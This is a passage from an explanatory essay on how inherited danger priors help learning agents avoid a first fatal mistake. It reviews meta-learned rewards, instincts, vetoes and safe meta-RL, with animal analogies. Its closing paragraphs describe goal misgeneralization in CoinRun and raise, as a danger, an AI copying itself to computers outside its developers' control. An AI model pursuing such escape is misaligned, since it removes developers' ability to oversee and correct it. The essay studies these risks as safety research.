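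With the original actions, RL², a method that transfers an entire learned policy, outperformed the inherited reward and performed well from the first episode. After the researchers reversed the actions, both RL² and another policy-transfer method generalised poorly. An aversion in the reward can thus outlast a change in how the animal moves, but it protects a newborn only after some learning. Researchers who need safe behaviour sooner can put it into the policy, as in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), which describes a learned policy that adapts quickly to new tasks while meeting safety requirements.

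These transfer tests changed the learner but kept the world the same. B was still worthless for the new agents, so the tests did not show how the reward would work with an unfamiliar harmful object.

### Teaching a known danger faster

A designer who already knows what an agent should avoid can look for the rewards that teach the agent fastest. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) did this in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, using a small grid with a goal and a square of lava. The agent sometimes slips sideways, so a step past the lava can end in it. The researchers specified the correct action for every square, then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find rewards between −1 and 1 that made each correct action better than its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

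| Reward | Each step | Goal | Lava | Correct preferences in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.04 | +1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Designed | −0.0223 | +0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |

The last column counts the steps on which the learner's preferred action was correct, averaged over 100 runs. By this measure, the designed reward reduced wrong preferences by more than a quarter. The lava penalty was already as large as the method allowed and did not change. But the goal became less valuable, so one fall into the lava now outweighed 1.6 visits to the goal instead of one.

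Sowerby and colleagues also explain why agents can learn the same best policy much faster from some rewards than from others. They consider how far ahead an agent has to look before the reward leads it to the correct action. Agents tended to learn faster from rewards that required less foresight, although the shortest horizon was not the best.

For a deadly danger, the most useful reward would make the agent turn back at the warning cue without having to foresee the harm. The lava grid could not produce such a reward because it had separate values only for steps, the goal and the lava, so the learner had to work out from experience that the squares beside the lava were risky. Since a run lasted 100,000 steps, falling in cannot have ended it. The experiment measured how quickly agents learned to prefer safe actions, not how many times they fell in before learning to.

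Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, allow for a designer whose advice may be wrong. The designer adds hints to the reward, and an outer search chooses how much weight to give them based on how well the agent does the original task. If a hint makes behaviour worse, the search can reduce its weight to zero. But the search could also discard good advice about a danger that never occurs in training. If the hedge were never dangerous in training, a hint to stay away from it would only reduce the amount of food the agent found.

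Gupta and colleagues' method assumes that the learner settles on a stable policy for each reward, but a learner that dies early does not. They also prove that potential-based shaping leaves a policy-gradient learner's average update unchanged and can make the updates noisier. A fear of the hedge added through shaping acts like an inborn expectation in a Q-learning rat, but it would on average have no effect on a policy-gradient rat.

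### Short stretches or whole lives

Zheng and colleagues could not trace the reward's influence through a whole life, because a life can contain thousands of policy updates. They traced it for five updates and trained a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the life. In Random ABC, the agent updated its policy every four steps, so five updates covered 20 steps.

The second network can partly make up for the missing future. If earlier agents came to harm long after entering some state, it can learn to predict a low return from that state. But the calculation credits the inner reward only with changes in behaviour over the next five updates. Suppose a mild dislike of fox smell takes 50 updates to keep a rat away from the hedge. The calculation would include only the first small changes in behaviour and could badly underestimate how useful the dislike was.

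Evolution strategies avoid this cut-off. They make many slightly altered copies of a reward function, run a learner through a whole life with each, and move the original towards the alterations that scored best. They don't need derivatives through the learner, so they work even when the learning process is too long or irregular to differentiate. But each life yields only one number, its final score, to guide changes to every part of the reward. The more parts there are, the more lives the search needs to separate useful changes from lucky ones.

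Both methods work poorly when catastrophes are so rare that most batches of simulated lives contain none, and Zheng and colleagues used batches of only 64 lives. When a catastrophe does occur, an evolution strategy penalizes every change made to that agent's reward, whether or not the change contributed. A meta-gradient could be more precise because it traces which rewards led to the fatal action, but only if the relevant learning happened within the last five updates.

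This comparison is based on how the methods work, and an experiment could well change it. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the field had until then severely lacked comparisons between ways of learning a learning algorithm.

### A hazard that appeared after the search

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a reward found by search against something the search had never included. The agents lived in small grid worlds with keys and doors. Each had four inner needs, which it could satisfy by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, or operating a door or box. Satisfying a need earned a reward in addition to the one for solving the task. The search adjusted twelve numbers that set how much each need mattered, how far an event relieved it, and how fast it returned.

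One search used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which also learns which numbers to change together, and the other drew candidates at random. Each tried 120 candidates and scored each one on six training runs. The top three from CMA-ES outscored the top three from random search. But when Metoyer tested all six finalists on 20 new runs each, every CMA-ES finalist scored lower than before, every random one scored higher, and the order reversed. He suspects the search had partly selected lucky scores, although this does not explain why the random finalists improved.

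Random search may have done so well because only a few choices mattered. Metoyer estimates that about one random candidate in 16 would get four important settings right, if no others mattered. An aversion to a single cue may be just as easy to find, since it can require only making one number negative. If so, the harder problem is to include the danger in enough of the simulated lives.

The winning CMA-ES reward helped on both training tasks and on a third that the search had not used, although agents fully solved the third in only 4 of 20 runs. Metoyer then changed one of the training tasks so that an action that had previously done nothing set all four needs to zero, and retrained agents on it. Agents solved the task in all 20 runs without this shortcut but in only 4 with it.

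Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the evolved numbers. Using the shortcut on the first step gave a reward of about 0.64, the most an agent could get from its needs in an entire episode. Three of the needs also never returned once satisfied, so after using the shortcut the agent gained no inner reward from picking up the key or opening the door. The search could not have selected against this weakness, because the shortcut did not exist in any of its test worlds.

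The shortcut wasted the agents' time but did not kill them, and this was one reward in one small world. Still, it directly tested a hazard that was absent during selection, and selection gave no protection against it. Metoyer recommends including anticipated exploits in the search, but this does not cover exploits that nobody anticipates. An automatic search for difficult environments could find some of these. According to *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jackson and colleagues used such a search while learning an update rule and made the rule more robust. However, this kind of search can find only dangers that the simulator can produce.

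### Searching for the learning rule itself

Some outer searches leave the reward unchanged and alter how the agent learns from it. Houthooft and colleagues searched for a loss function, the quantity a learner tries to reduce, that could depend on the agent's history. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues went further and learned a complete update rule, including what the agent should predict. Their search produced an alternative to a value function. They trained the rule only in toy environments, but it also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

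A larger project followed in Oh, Farquhar and colleagues' *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes its later version, in which a neural network supplies the agent with targets for its actions, predictions of value and other internal signals. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the first version outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. It also worked on games not used to discover it, including NetHack, and training on more varied environments improved the rule further.

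These main results are game scores. A character can die in NetHack, but a high score does not show whether an agent avoided a danger on first encountering it or learned to avoid it after losing many games. Testing for avoidance on first encounter would require counting deaths early in training and comparing dangers that were common during the rule's discovery with dangers that were absent.

The discovered rule makes predictions that could help warn of danger. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues found that some of its signals anticipate events with large rewards, and a signal that anticipated large losses would be a warning. But an update rule needs experience to work on, and a new agent has none. The rule is therefore closer to a rat's readiness to connect taste with illness than to an inborn fear of foxes. It might let an agent learn a great deal from one near miss, if the agent survived it.

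### Rewards written by language models

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues had a language model write the reward as program code and used an evolutionary search to improve it. According to Metoyer's summary, they reported that these rewards outperformed expert-written ones on most of their tasks. The result shows how well agents performed the tasks, but not whether the rewards would keep an agent away from something fatal.

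The same is true of Habitats, the 2026 system in which reward programs written by language models compete. Its results concern varied behaviour and performance on new tasks, not protection from danger.

Language models still have an advantage over the other searches. People have written a great deal about lava, so a model could penalise going near it before any simulated agent had touched it. This knowledge comes from human deaths outside the simulation. Gradient search cannot draw on it, nor can evolution strategies that start from random numbers.

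Selection could then remove penalties that the model had supplied. If the test worlds contain no lava, for example, a penalty for approaching it can only cause needless detours, so the next version of the code may leave it out. Engineers could prevent this by keeping certain penalties fixed while the search changes the rest, but they would have to decide in advance which ones to protect.

An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would give a language model a description of a world that contains a familiar danger, but leave that danger out of the training runs. They would then compare the rewards from before and after selection by counting deaths in a separate test where the danger is present. Repeating the test with a second danger, invented for the experiment and left out of the description, would show how much of the protection came from what people had already written.

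## Can inherited knowledge prevent the first fatal mistake?

Suppose a search has worked, and a rat is born with a reward function that makes the smell of fox very unpleasant. If its policy is random at birth, the rat is still as likely to step towards the hedge as away from it. The reward function scores a step only after the rat has taken it, and the rat has to learn from that score before its behaviour changes. Kanagawa and Doya's fearful newborn prey had the same problem.

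The aversion can still save the rat if the smell reaches it early enough and it learns quickly. Otherwise the rat has to inherit something more than a reward function.

### How early the warning has to come

Imagine a corridor that ends in a lethal cell. An agent can sense a warning cue, such as the smell of fox, only from the K cells nearest the lethal cell. It has just entered the outermost of those K cells, and at each step it moves one cell forward or back with equal probability.

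Number the cells from 0, the lethal one, to K + 1, the first cell without the cue. Let D(x) be the probability that an agent in cell x dies before it leaves the zone. The next step is equally likely to lead to either neighbouring cell, so D(x) is the average of D(x − 1) and D(x + 1). The probability therefore falls in equal steps from 1 in cell 0 to 0 in cell K + 1. There are K + 1 of these steps and the agent starts one step from the safe end, so

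D(K) = 1 / (K + 1)

With two cells of warning, one agent in three dies on its first visit. With nine, one in ten does.

The strength of the aversion does not appear in this formula. A visit lasts only K steps on average, so an agent that learns in batches of 1,024 steps will usually have left or died before it learns anything, however large the penalty at each step.

An agent that learns after every step does better. Suppose one punished step forward stops it from ever stepping forward from that cell again. It then dies only if its first move from each of the K cells is forward, which has probability 1/2^K. An agent can also inherit some caution in the policy itself. If a newborn steps back three times out of four and learns nothing during the visit, it dies with probability 2 / (3^(K+1) − 1).

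| Cells of warning (K) | Random policy, no learning during the visit | Random policy, one lesson per cell | Born stepping back three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 29,524 |

In the top row, the aversion doesn't help even the fastest learner on its first visit, because the first step that could teach it anything also kills it. With nine cells of warning, the same aversion saves nearly every fast learner. A learner that applied one lesson to the smell wherever it occurred would need only two cells of warning to be completely safe.

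An inherited reward can prevent a first fatal mistake only if it responds to a cue far enough from the harm for the newborn to learn in time. If the warning is short or learning is slow, the newborn also needs inherited knowledge that works before it has learned anything.

### Where to put the knowledge

Inherited knowledge of danger (a danger prior) can be built into an agent's reward function, its initial value predictions, its initial policy, or a separate veto that replaces dangerous actions. These four forms differ in what they do when the agent first encounters a cue and in what happens to them afterwards.

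| Place | At first contact | Can later learning erase it? | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Nothing until the agent has taken a step and learned from it | No, though a larger reward can outweigh it | Little at first, then lasting avoidance |
| Starting values | The agent turns back, except when it explores at random | Yes, through harmless visits or forgetting | The agent seldom collects the evidence that would correct it |
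| Starting policy | The agent usually turns back | Yes, and quickly if the reward favours going forward | Less at first, and then whatever the reward encourages |
| Veto | The agent cannot take the action | No | The agent never finds out what lies beyond, and may get stuck |

Starting values protect a rat well in the corridor. Suppose it is born expecting −10 at the hedge, and that it chooses one step in ten at random and otherwise takes the action with the best prediction. Half of the random steps go back, so it steps forward only 5 per cent of the time. With two cells of warning, it dies on about one visit in 381.

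A cautious starting policy can be just as safe on the first visit, but the caution may not last. If food near the hedge is good and the reward function doesn't penalize going near foxes, every safe meal makes the rat bolder. This is the shielding problem from Ackley and Littman's population. An aversion in the reward function complements a cautious starting policy, because the policy keeps the rat alive for its first few visits and the aversion then prevents learning from undoing the caution.

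A veto needs the least warning. In the corridor, it has to block only the final step, so one cell of warning is enough. But the agent must recognise that step correctly every time, and if the danger later disappears, it cannot discover this by trying the step.

### An instinct that evolves with the learner

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, evolved a veto that works by degrees. Each of their agents has two neural networks. The policy network proposes a movement, adds random noise in order to explore, and learns during life. The instinct network receives the same sensory inputs but never changes during life. For each direction of movement, it outputs an action of its own and a number s between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the policy's action gets through:

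final action = s × policy's action + (1 − s) × instinct's action

Suppose the policy proposes moving 0.08 east, into a hazard, and the instinct proposes moving 0.08 west. If s is 0.25, the agent moves 0.04 west. If s is 1, the policy has full control.

An evolutionary search set all the weights of the instinct network, along with the policy's starting weights, its learning rate and the amount of noise in its actions. Each generation had 480 agents, and mutated copies of the best tenth formed the next. Agents did not inherit what their parents had learned.

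The agents lived on a square map with four hazard zones. Each started in the centre and had to reach one of four goals it could not see. It sensed its own position and its distance from nearby hazards, and its reward depended on how close it was to the goal. In each life it explored for 2,000 steps, in trips of up to 20 steps, then updated its policy once and made a final trip without noise. It did this for every goal, and its policy went back to the inherited weights each time.

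Fitness combined the reward from the final trip with a penalty of 10 for every exploratory step in a hazard zone. The search therefore favoured agents that avoided hazards while they were learning, not only afterwards.

Grbic and Risi then tested the best agents over about 4,000 steps of exploration and one update. They compared these agents with agents evolved without an instinct network, an untrained agent, and agents missing one of the two evolved parts. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Distance scores closer to zero are better.

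| Agent | Steps in hazard zones | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct, random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Random policy, no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |

An average of 0.05 means that if the zones had been deadly, at most about one agent in twenty would have died while learning. Agents evolved without an instinct were just as safe, but they could not reliably reach the goals. The instinct let agents explore boldly enough to learn where the goal was without committing more violations.

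The agents with an evolved instinct and a random policy most resemble the newborn in the corridor. Their instinct cut violations by more than half, and Grbic and Risi say it can steer a random policy away from hazards. But these agents still spent an average of 33 steps in the zones, so hardly any would have survived if the zones had been deadly. The evolved policy without its instinct averaged only 8.6 steps. Much of the protection therefore came from the starting policy, and the instinct worked well only with the kind of policy it had evolved alongside.

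The evolved instinct changed the agent's direction of movement near a hazard rather than simply stopping it, so the policy kept some influence. However, on a map without hazards, populations without an instinct network mastered the task sooner, probably because evolving two networks together is harder than evolving one.

The four zones never moved, and the agents could sense their own coordinates, so the instinct may encode which parts of the map to avoid more than what a hazard looks like. Testing the agents with the zones moved would show whether it does.

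### Training an instinct where mistakes are allowed

Evolving an instinct this way takes a lot of computation, because every candidate has to go through several lifetimes of learning before the search can score it. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) replaced the evolutionary search with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single task, then passed the finished instinct to new learners.

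They began by training a policy to reach a target on a map with no hazards, so it learned to go straight there. They then froze this policy, put 24 hazards on the map, and trained an instinct network to restrain it. The frozen policy didn't avoid hazards, which was useful at this stage because it gave the instinct network plenty of collisions to learn from.

The instinct's reward at each step was

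(1 − 100h) × m × progress × 15

Here h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, m is the share of control that the instinct leaves to the policy, and progress is how much closer the agent gets to the target. If the agent gets 0.01 closer on safe ground with the policy in full control, the instinct receives a reward of 0.15. The same step inside a hazard gives it −14.85. On safe ground, the instinct receives the most reward when it leaves a successful policy in control, which discourages it from blocking everything.

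Under the formula, an instinct that takes full control (m = 0) earns zero reward even inside a hazard. If the agent is moving away from the target inside a hazard, two of the factors are negative, so the instinct earns a positive reward. Either effect might explain some of the remaining collisions.

The 2021 instinct also received the policy's proposed action as an input. The 2020 instinct had evolved to work with a certain kind of policy, but the new one could respond to the proposed actions of an unfamiliar policy, which matters when the policy starts out random.

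Grbic and Risi combined the finished instinct with random policies on two new tasks. In Buttons, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In Push, it had to get through a grid of 20 hazards before it could push a box to a target. They compared this combination with a random policy without the instinct, and with a policy carried over from the first task, where it had been trained.

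Both alternatives collided with hazards far more often. The experienced policy kept some of its caution, but its collisions on Push rose sharply when it began to explore. This is the weakness of storing a danger prior in the starting policy. Grbic and Risi warn that such an agent may also forget its caution while it retrains.

The agents with an instinct almost completely avoided the hazards on Push. On Buttons, they had a median of 608 collisions per training run. A run consisted of roughly 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, so they collided about once every 106 episodes. This is an excellent record for a robot that can withstand collisions. But at that rate, an agent that died at its first collision would last about a hundred episodes, or somewhat more if the collisions came in clusters, and would miss nearly all of its training.

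The protected agents moved more slowly and scored slightly lower on Buttons. Sometimes hazards between them and the button kept them from moving at all. On Push, their typical score was similar to the other agents'. The penalty for collisions affects how cautious an instinct becomes, and Grbic and Risi had to tune it by hand.

They also assumed that hazards would look the same to the agent in every task. Other kinds of veto need different assumptions. Grbic and Risi describe a "shield" by Alshiekh and colleagues, which blocks any action that would break a safety rule, but engineers have to write the rules in formal logic beforehand. Later work developed vetoes that instead use a learned estimate of how likely each action is to lead to harm.

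### Learning to explore new tasks safely

Meta-learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Since 2025, several groups have tried to keep such agents safe while they adapt.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* adds a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of staying safe forever if the agent takes an action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the estimate is too low, a second policy trained only for safety chooses the action instead. The estimate depends on the agent's surroundings and on what the agent has observed about the current task, since the same action may be harmless in one task and dangerous in another.

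The tests used a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one, the robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 but never exceed 1.5, so some tasks rewarded it for breaking the limit. It trained on 100 targets and faced 30 others in the test. Violations stayed close to zero. With a standard meta-learning method that had no safety mechanism, the robot broke the limit many times. Adding a penalty for average violations reduced them but left them well above zero. These results come from three training runs per method.

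The speed limit stayed the same throughout each experiment. A new target could lead the robot to exceed it in a new way, but training had already included many violations of that limit. Speeding was therefore comparable to a danger that the rat's ancestors had faced, because the critic had already learned about it in training.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee of safety at test time. Training takes place in a simulator, where agents may break the rules, and produces a set of high-scoring policies for different worlds and one cautious policy that is safe in all of them. In the real world, the agent starts with the cautious policy. It then tries the policy with the highest predicted reward in a small share of episodes. If the results match the predictions, the share grows. If they don't, the agent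 drops that policy and tries another.

The first share depends on the cautious policy's safety margin. With a margin of 1 and a discount of 0.9, for example, it is 1/21 of episodes, or just under 5 per cent, ignoring errors in the estimates. Even if the bold policy performed as badly as possible, the average over all episodes would stay within the limit.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent tries is safe in this sense. They assume that one policy is safe by some margin in every possible world, and that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. They leave the case where the distributions differ to future work.

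"Safe" here refers to an average, which matters when a single mistake can be fatal. In the experiment, an agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid on which its moves sometimes went astray. Each step in a red cell added a penalty of 10, and the limit on the average total penalty was 1.5. Ignoring discounting, an agent could take one step into a red cell in 15 per cent of its episodes and still count as safe, which would not be safe exploration if red cells were fatal.

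In ten test worlds, all four methods stayed within the limit, including two that did no meta-learning. All four started from the same cautious policy, so inheriting that policy seems to have been enough for safety. The collection of bolder policies helped the agent improve faster and roughly halved the reward it lost while learning, compared with the best alternative.

### Dangers that give no warning

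The remaining experiments have no warning cue. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained agents that adapt without changing their networks. The network's input includes a record of everything that has happened so far, and its behaviour changes as the record grows. In one world, the agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid with 25 hidden obstacles and senses only its own position, so it finds an obstacle by stepping on it.

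During training, the obstacles clustered near the centre of the map, but in the tests they clustered near the edges, so the agents had to inherit a way of learning from collisions rather than knowledge of particular places. Their collisions decreased and their rewards increased from one episode to the next, which shows that they did. Two meta-learning methods that adjust an agent's weights on each new task did not reduce their violations in the same tests.

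A user can also give Moeini and colleagues' agent a budget of permitted harm for each episode. The agent explores more boldly and earns more reward with a larger budget. This suits a robot that can survive a few bumps. But when the first touch kills, the only acceptable budget is zero, and an agent that discovers obstacles by touching them cannot both explore and stay within that budget. Moeini and colleagues warn that their framework does not eliminate risk, particularly from unmodelled hazards.

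*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceeded such budgets while adapting. Its method, A-Lag, predicts the immediate harm from each action, multiplies the action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted harm), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, one harmless and one with a predicted harm of 2, setting λ to 1 lowers the harmful action's probability from 50 to 12 per cent. λ rises after an episode that goes over budget and falls after one that stays under.

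But λ starts at zero on every new task, so the correction does nothing during the first episode. As one would expect, violations dropped after the first episode in all five environments. The table compares A-Lag with a method without this correction, in the four environments where both rates are available.

| Environment | Episodes over budget without the correction | Episodes over budget with A-Lag |
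|---|---|---|
| Point robot, unseen hazards | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car robot, unseen hazards | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Two-legged runner, unknown speed limit | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Four-legged runner, unknown speed limit | 35.6% | 18.4% |

The four-legged runner benefited most from A-Lag, but its violations became larger as they became rarer. Episodes that went over budget did so by about 12 on average with A-Lag, compared with 6 without it. A-Lag also earned less reward in four of the five environments.

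These agents inherit a good way of reacting to harm, but they can use it only after the first harm has happened. Their situation matches the top row of the corridor table, except that the last cell of warning is also gone. A better learning method cannot prevent the first harm, because until an agent touches something, it has no evidence that one unexplored square is worse than another. The only inherited knowledge that would help is general caution, such as avoiding unexplored squares, but an agent cautious enough to avoid the first harm would never find the goal.

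### Who pays for the first mistakes?

When a newborn avoids its first fatal mistake, other individuals have usually made it already. In Grbic and Risi's 2020 experiment, the 480 members of the first generation spent a total of about 70,000 steps in the hazard zones, if they entered them as often as the untrained agents in the final test. Ni and Kamgarpour's method explicitly permits violations during training and forbids them afterwards.

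Letting a training population make fatal mistakes so that later agents inherit the knowledge is well worth doing in a simulator, where no real robot breaks and engineers can run far more catastrophes than any breeding population could survive. On real machines, or around people, those mistakes would cause the harm that the inherited knowledge should prevent. The training therefore has to happen in simulation, and the protection is only as good as the simulation's model of the danger.

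A small inaccuracy in the simulator can greatly increase the agent's risk of dying in the corridor. Suppose engineers train an agent in a simulator where it can sense the danger from nine cells away, and it learns to step back three times out of four when it senses it. The agent dies on one visit in 29,524, so the engineers would probably see no deaths in 1,000 simulated visits. If the real sensor works only from two cells away, the same agent with the same behavior dies on one visit in 13.

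One precaution is to make the simulation harsher than the world is likely to be. Ni and Kamgarpour took their cautious policy from the noisiest grid world in their range, because a policy that was safe there was safe at every lower noise level. Engineers could likewise train the corridor agent with only two cells of warning, and it would be even safer with nine. But they would first have to suspect that the sensor might give less warning than expected.

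## Does an inherited aversion still protect when the world changes?

An inherited aversion to the smell of fox protects a rat as long as the smell indicates foxes and the rat keeps avoiding it. The aversion may stop protecting the rat if a cat replaces the foxes, if the rat gets used to the smell, or if hunger outweighs the aversion. A rat that learns may also come to want things that its inherited rewards never specified. AI safety researchers disagree sharply about how much they can learn from evolution about how such new wants arise.

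### Lizards that let people walk up to them

Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people come very close. He thought they had lost their escape behaviour because predators were rare there. In the formula for the advantage of an aversion, pde − c, the chance p of meeting the danger falls to zero, but the loss c from false alarms remains.

Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, compared published measurements for 66 species of lizard. For each species, researchers had walked steadily towards lizards and recorded how near they got before the animals ran. Island species let people come closer than mainland species did, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland. This held after Cooper and colleagues allowed for the walker's speed and the lizard's size.

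Chuckwallas, a group of large desert lizards, let people come much closer on islands than on the mainland. A mainland species ran when the researcher was 18.9 metres away, a species on islands about 11 kilometres offshore ran at 4.5 metres, and another species 37 kilometres offshore ran at 1.4 metres. Size cannot explain the island species' tameness, because both are larger than the mainland species and larger lizards generally run sooner.

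Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues compared populations of a single species, the Aegean wall lizard, in *Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii*. Rising seas had split the lizard's range into many islands, which now have different sets of predators. One researcher, always in the same clothes, approached 913 lizards on 37 islands and at one mainland site. Lizards ran sooner where there were more kinds of predator, and birds and mammals made the most difference.

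The length of isolation also seemed to matter. Among 17 islets that split directly from large, predator-rich islands, lizards that had been isolated for longer let the researcher come closer, even after accounting for current predators. But two extreme islets account for much of this trend. Lizards on Mando, isolated for 4 years, fled when the researcher was 2.7 metres away on average, compared with 1 metre on Chtenia, isolated for about 450,000 years. On Mikri Vigla, which has had no land bridge for about 6,100 years and has no predators today, the seven lizards tested still fled at 2.6 metres.

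These lizards can also shed their tails to distract an attacker, but this defence followed a different pattern. In the laboratory, lizards from islands with fewer kinds of predator shed their tails less readily. Taking into account how long each island had been isolated did not improve predictions of how readily they did so.

Tameness can appear quickly. In 1971, researchers moved ten adult Italian wall lizards from one small Croatian island to another. Vervust, Grbac and Van Damme (2007) found that the descendants had shorter hind legs and sprinted more slowly than lizards on the original island (*Differences in morphology, performance and behaviour between recently diverged populations*). Cooper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the distance at which lizards flee can shrink within 30 years.

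That is fast for selection. Suppose wariness depends on one inherited difference, and the share of wary lizards falls from 90 to 10 per cent in 30 generations. Wary lizards would have to leave about 14 per cent fewer offspring than tame ones in every generation, which seems a large loss from needless running. The ten founders may instead have been unusually tame, or each lizard may learn that nothing is chasing it. Cooper and colleagues expect that genetic change is involved but acknowledge that they did not study it and have no direct evidence that fewer predators caused the tameness. The review *How to behave when marooned* lists other comparisons of island and mainland animals in which it is unclear whether selection or individual flexibility was responsible.

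Not all island animals are tame. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, researchers chased lizards on seven islands and on the nearby mainland. On the islands 58 per cent escaped, compared with 14 per cent on the mainland. The subtitle raises the possibility that people had been collecting too many specimens, which would make the researchers part of the danger. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an island population of rattlesnakes that is more defensive than its mainland relatives.

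Some fears also outlast the animals that caused them. Cooper and colleagues mention deer that may have kept their response to a big cat for thousands of years after it disappeared. One hypothesis is that a species loses its defences quickly when all its predators are gone but keeps them if even one remains. This would make sense if a single aversion protects against several predators, because it would still be useful against any predator that is left.

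### When a predator arrives

Tame animals do well until predators arrive. According to *What Need for Speed?*, feral cats alone have caused at least 48 documented extinctions of island species.

Menorca's native lizard disappeared from the main island after people introduced foreign predators, though it survives elsewhere. In *From tameness to wariness*, researchers exposed lizards from three surviving populations to the scent of snakes, and the lizards behaved just as they did with an odourless control. An introduced lizard species on Menorca reacted to the scent of one of the same snakes by moving in slow motion and waving its tail. The native lizards may have lost the ability to react to snake scent, or their ancestors may never have had it.

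When a new predator arrives, p is no longer zero, so selection can act on wariness again. Wariness sometimes increases after cats arrive, but only if the population contains some wary animals and enough of them survive.

An inherited preference can also be worse than having none. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a cue that led an animal's ancestors to a good choice now leads it to a bad one. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon. On a dark beach this takes them to the sea, but artificial lights can lead them to a road instead. The farmer's grain-flavoured bait is also an evolutionary trap.

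An inherited aversion can also lead an animal into danger. If a farmer sprays fox scent on the safe half of a field and leaves poison on the other half, the rats with the strongest fear of foxes will be the most likely to eat the poison. To avoid it, the rats would need a different cue that still distinguishes the safe half from the dangerous one.

### Getting used to the smell, or accepting it

An animal may stop responding to a cue even when it still signals danger. Animals often respond less after many harmless encounters, which biologists call habituation. The British Ornithologists' Union reports that seabirds at one site let researchers come closer after several visits, probably because the birds had learned that these visitors were harmless. This spares them needless alarms, but it could get them killed if the next visitor is a hunter.

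How easily a rat habituates to a dangerous place depends on where its inherited aversion is stored. Suppose a rat is born predicting a value of −10 for feeding at the hedge, and after each visit it corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error. If a meal at the hedge is worth 2 and a meal in the open is worth 1, the rat will rate the hedge above the open soil after 24 harmless meals there. Few rats survive that many visits if the fox is always around. But if the fox goes away for a season, any rat that keeps trying the hedge can lose its caution and still be feeding there when the fox returns.

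An aversion in the reward function does not wear off in this way, because every visit brings the same unpleasant smell. But a larger reward can still outweigh it. Suppose the smell is worth −1.5. A meal at the hedge is then worth 0.5 in total, which is less than a meal in the open, so the rat stays in the open. In a dry year when the open soil yields only 0.3, the rat goes to the hedge, although the fox is as dangerous as before.

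The simulated running robot in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* likewise kept breaking its speed limit despite a penalty for doing so.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that bodily needs with lethal limits work more like conditions to satisfy than quantities to maximise. Suppose a rat must keep its average risk of death at or below 10 per cent per trip, and the hedge carries a risk of 20 per cent while the open soil carries none. The rat can go to the hedge on at most half its trips, however good the grain there becomes. No fixed penalty for visiting the hedge reliably produces this behaviour, because a small penalty always leaves the hedge the better choice and a large one always favours the open soil. A limit therefore protects the rat when the grain improves in a way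 that a fixed dislike cannot, though the rat still has to estimate the risk correctly.

### When the learned goal is not the reward

In the failures described so far, either the inherited cue was wrong or the response to it was too weak. A learner can also go wrong after a correct reward function has trained it well. Many learners choose actions using a learned prediction of reward, such as a value function, rather than the reward function itself. Training makes the two agree in situations the learner has met, but they can differ in new ones. The agent may then still act competently but pursue something other than what its reward was meant to encourage, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization.

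In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, where it had to run through levels full of obstacles and collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Reaching the end and getting the coin had brought the same reward throughout training, so the reward had not favoured either goal.

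An animal can generalize wrongly from what an inherited aversion teaches it. Suppose a young rat learns to avoid a hedge because it smells of fox. The rat may have learned to avoid foxes, or only to avoid hedges. If it moves to a field where the fox lives in a ditch, a rat that learned only about hedges will head for the ditch without hesitation. Its inherited aversion to the smell can correct this mistake, but only if the rat smells the fox early enough to escape.

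In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might use the brain's learning methods, stresses that the reward function can update the learned values only after the agent has carried out a plan. He thinks some plans, such as the agent copying itself to computers outside its developers' control, could be too dangerous to carry out even once.

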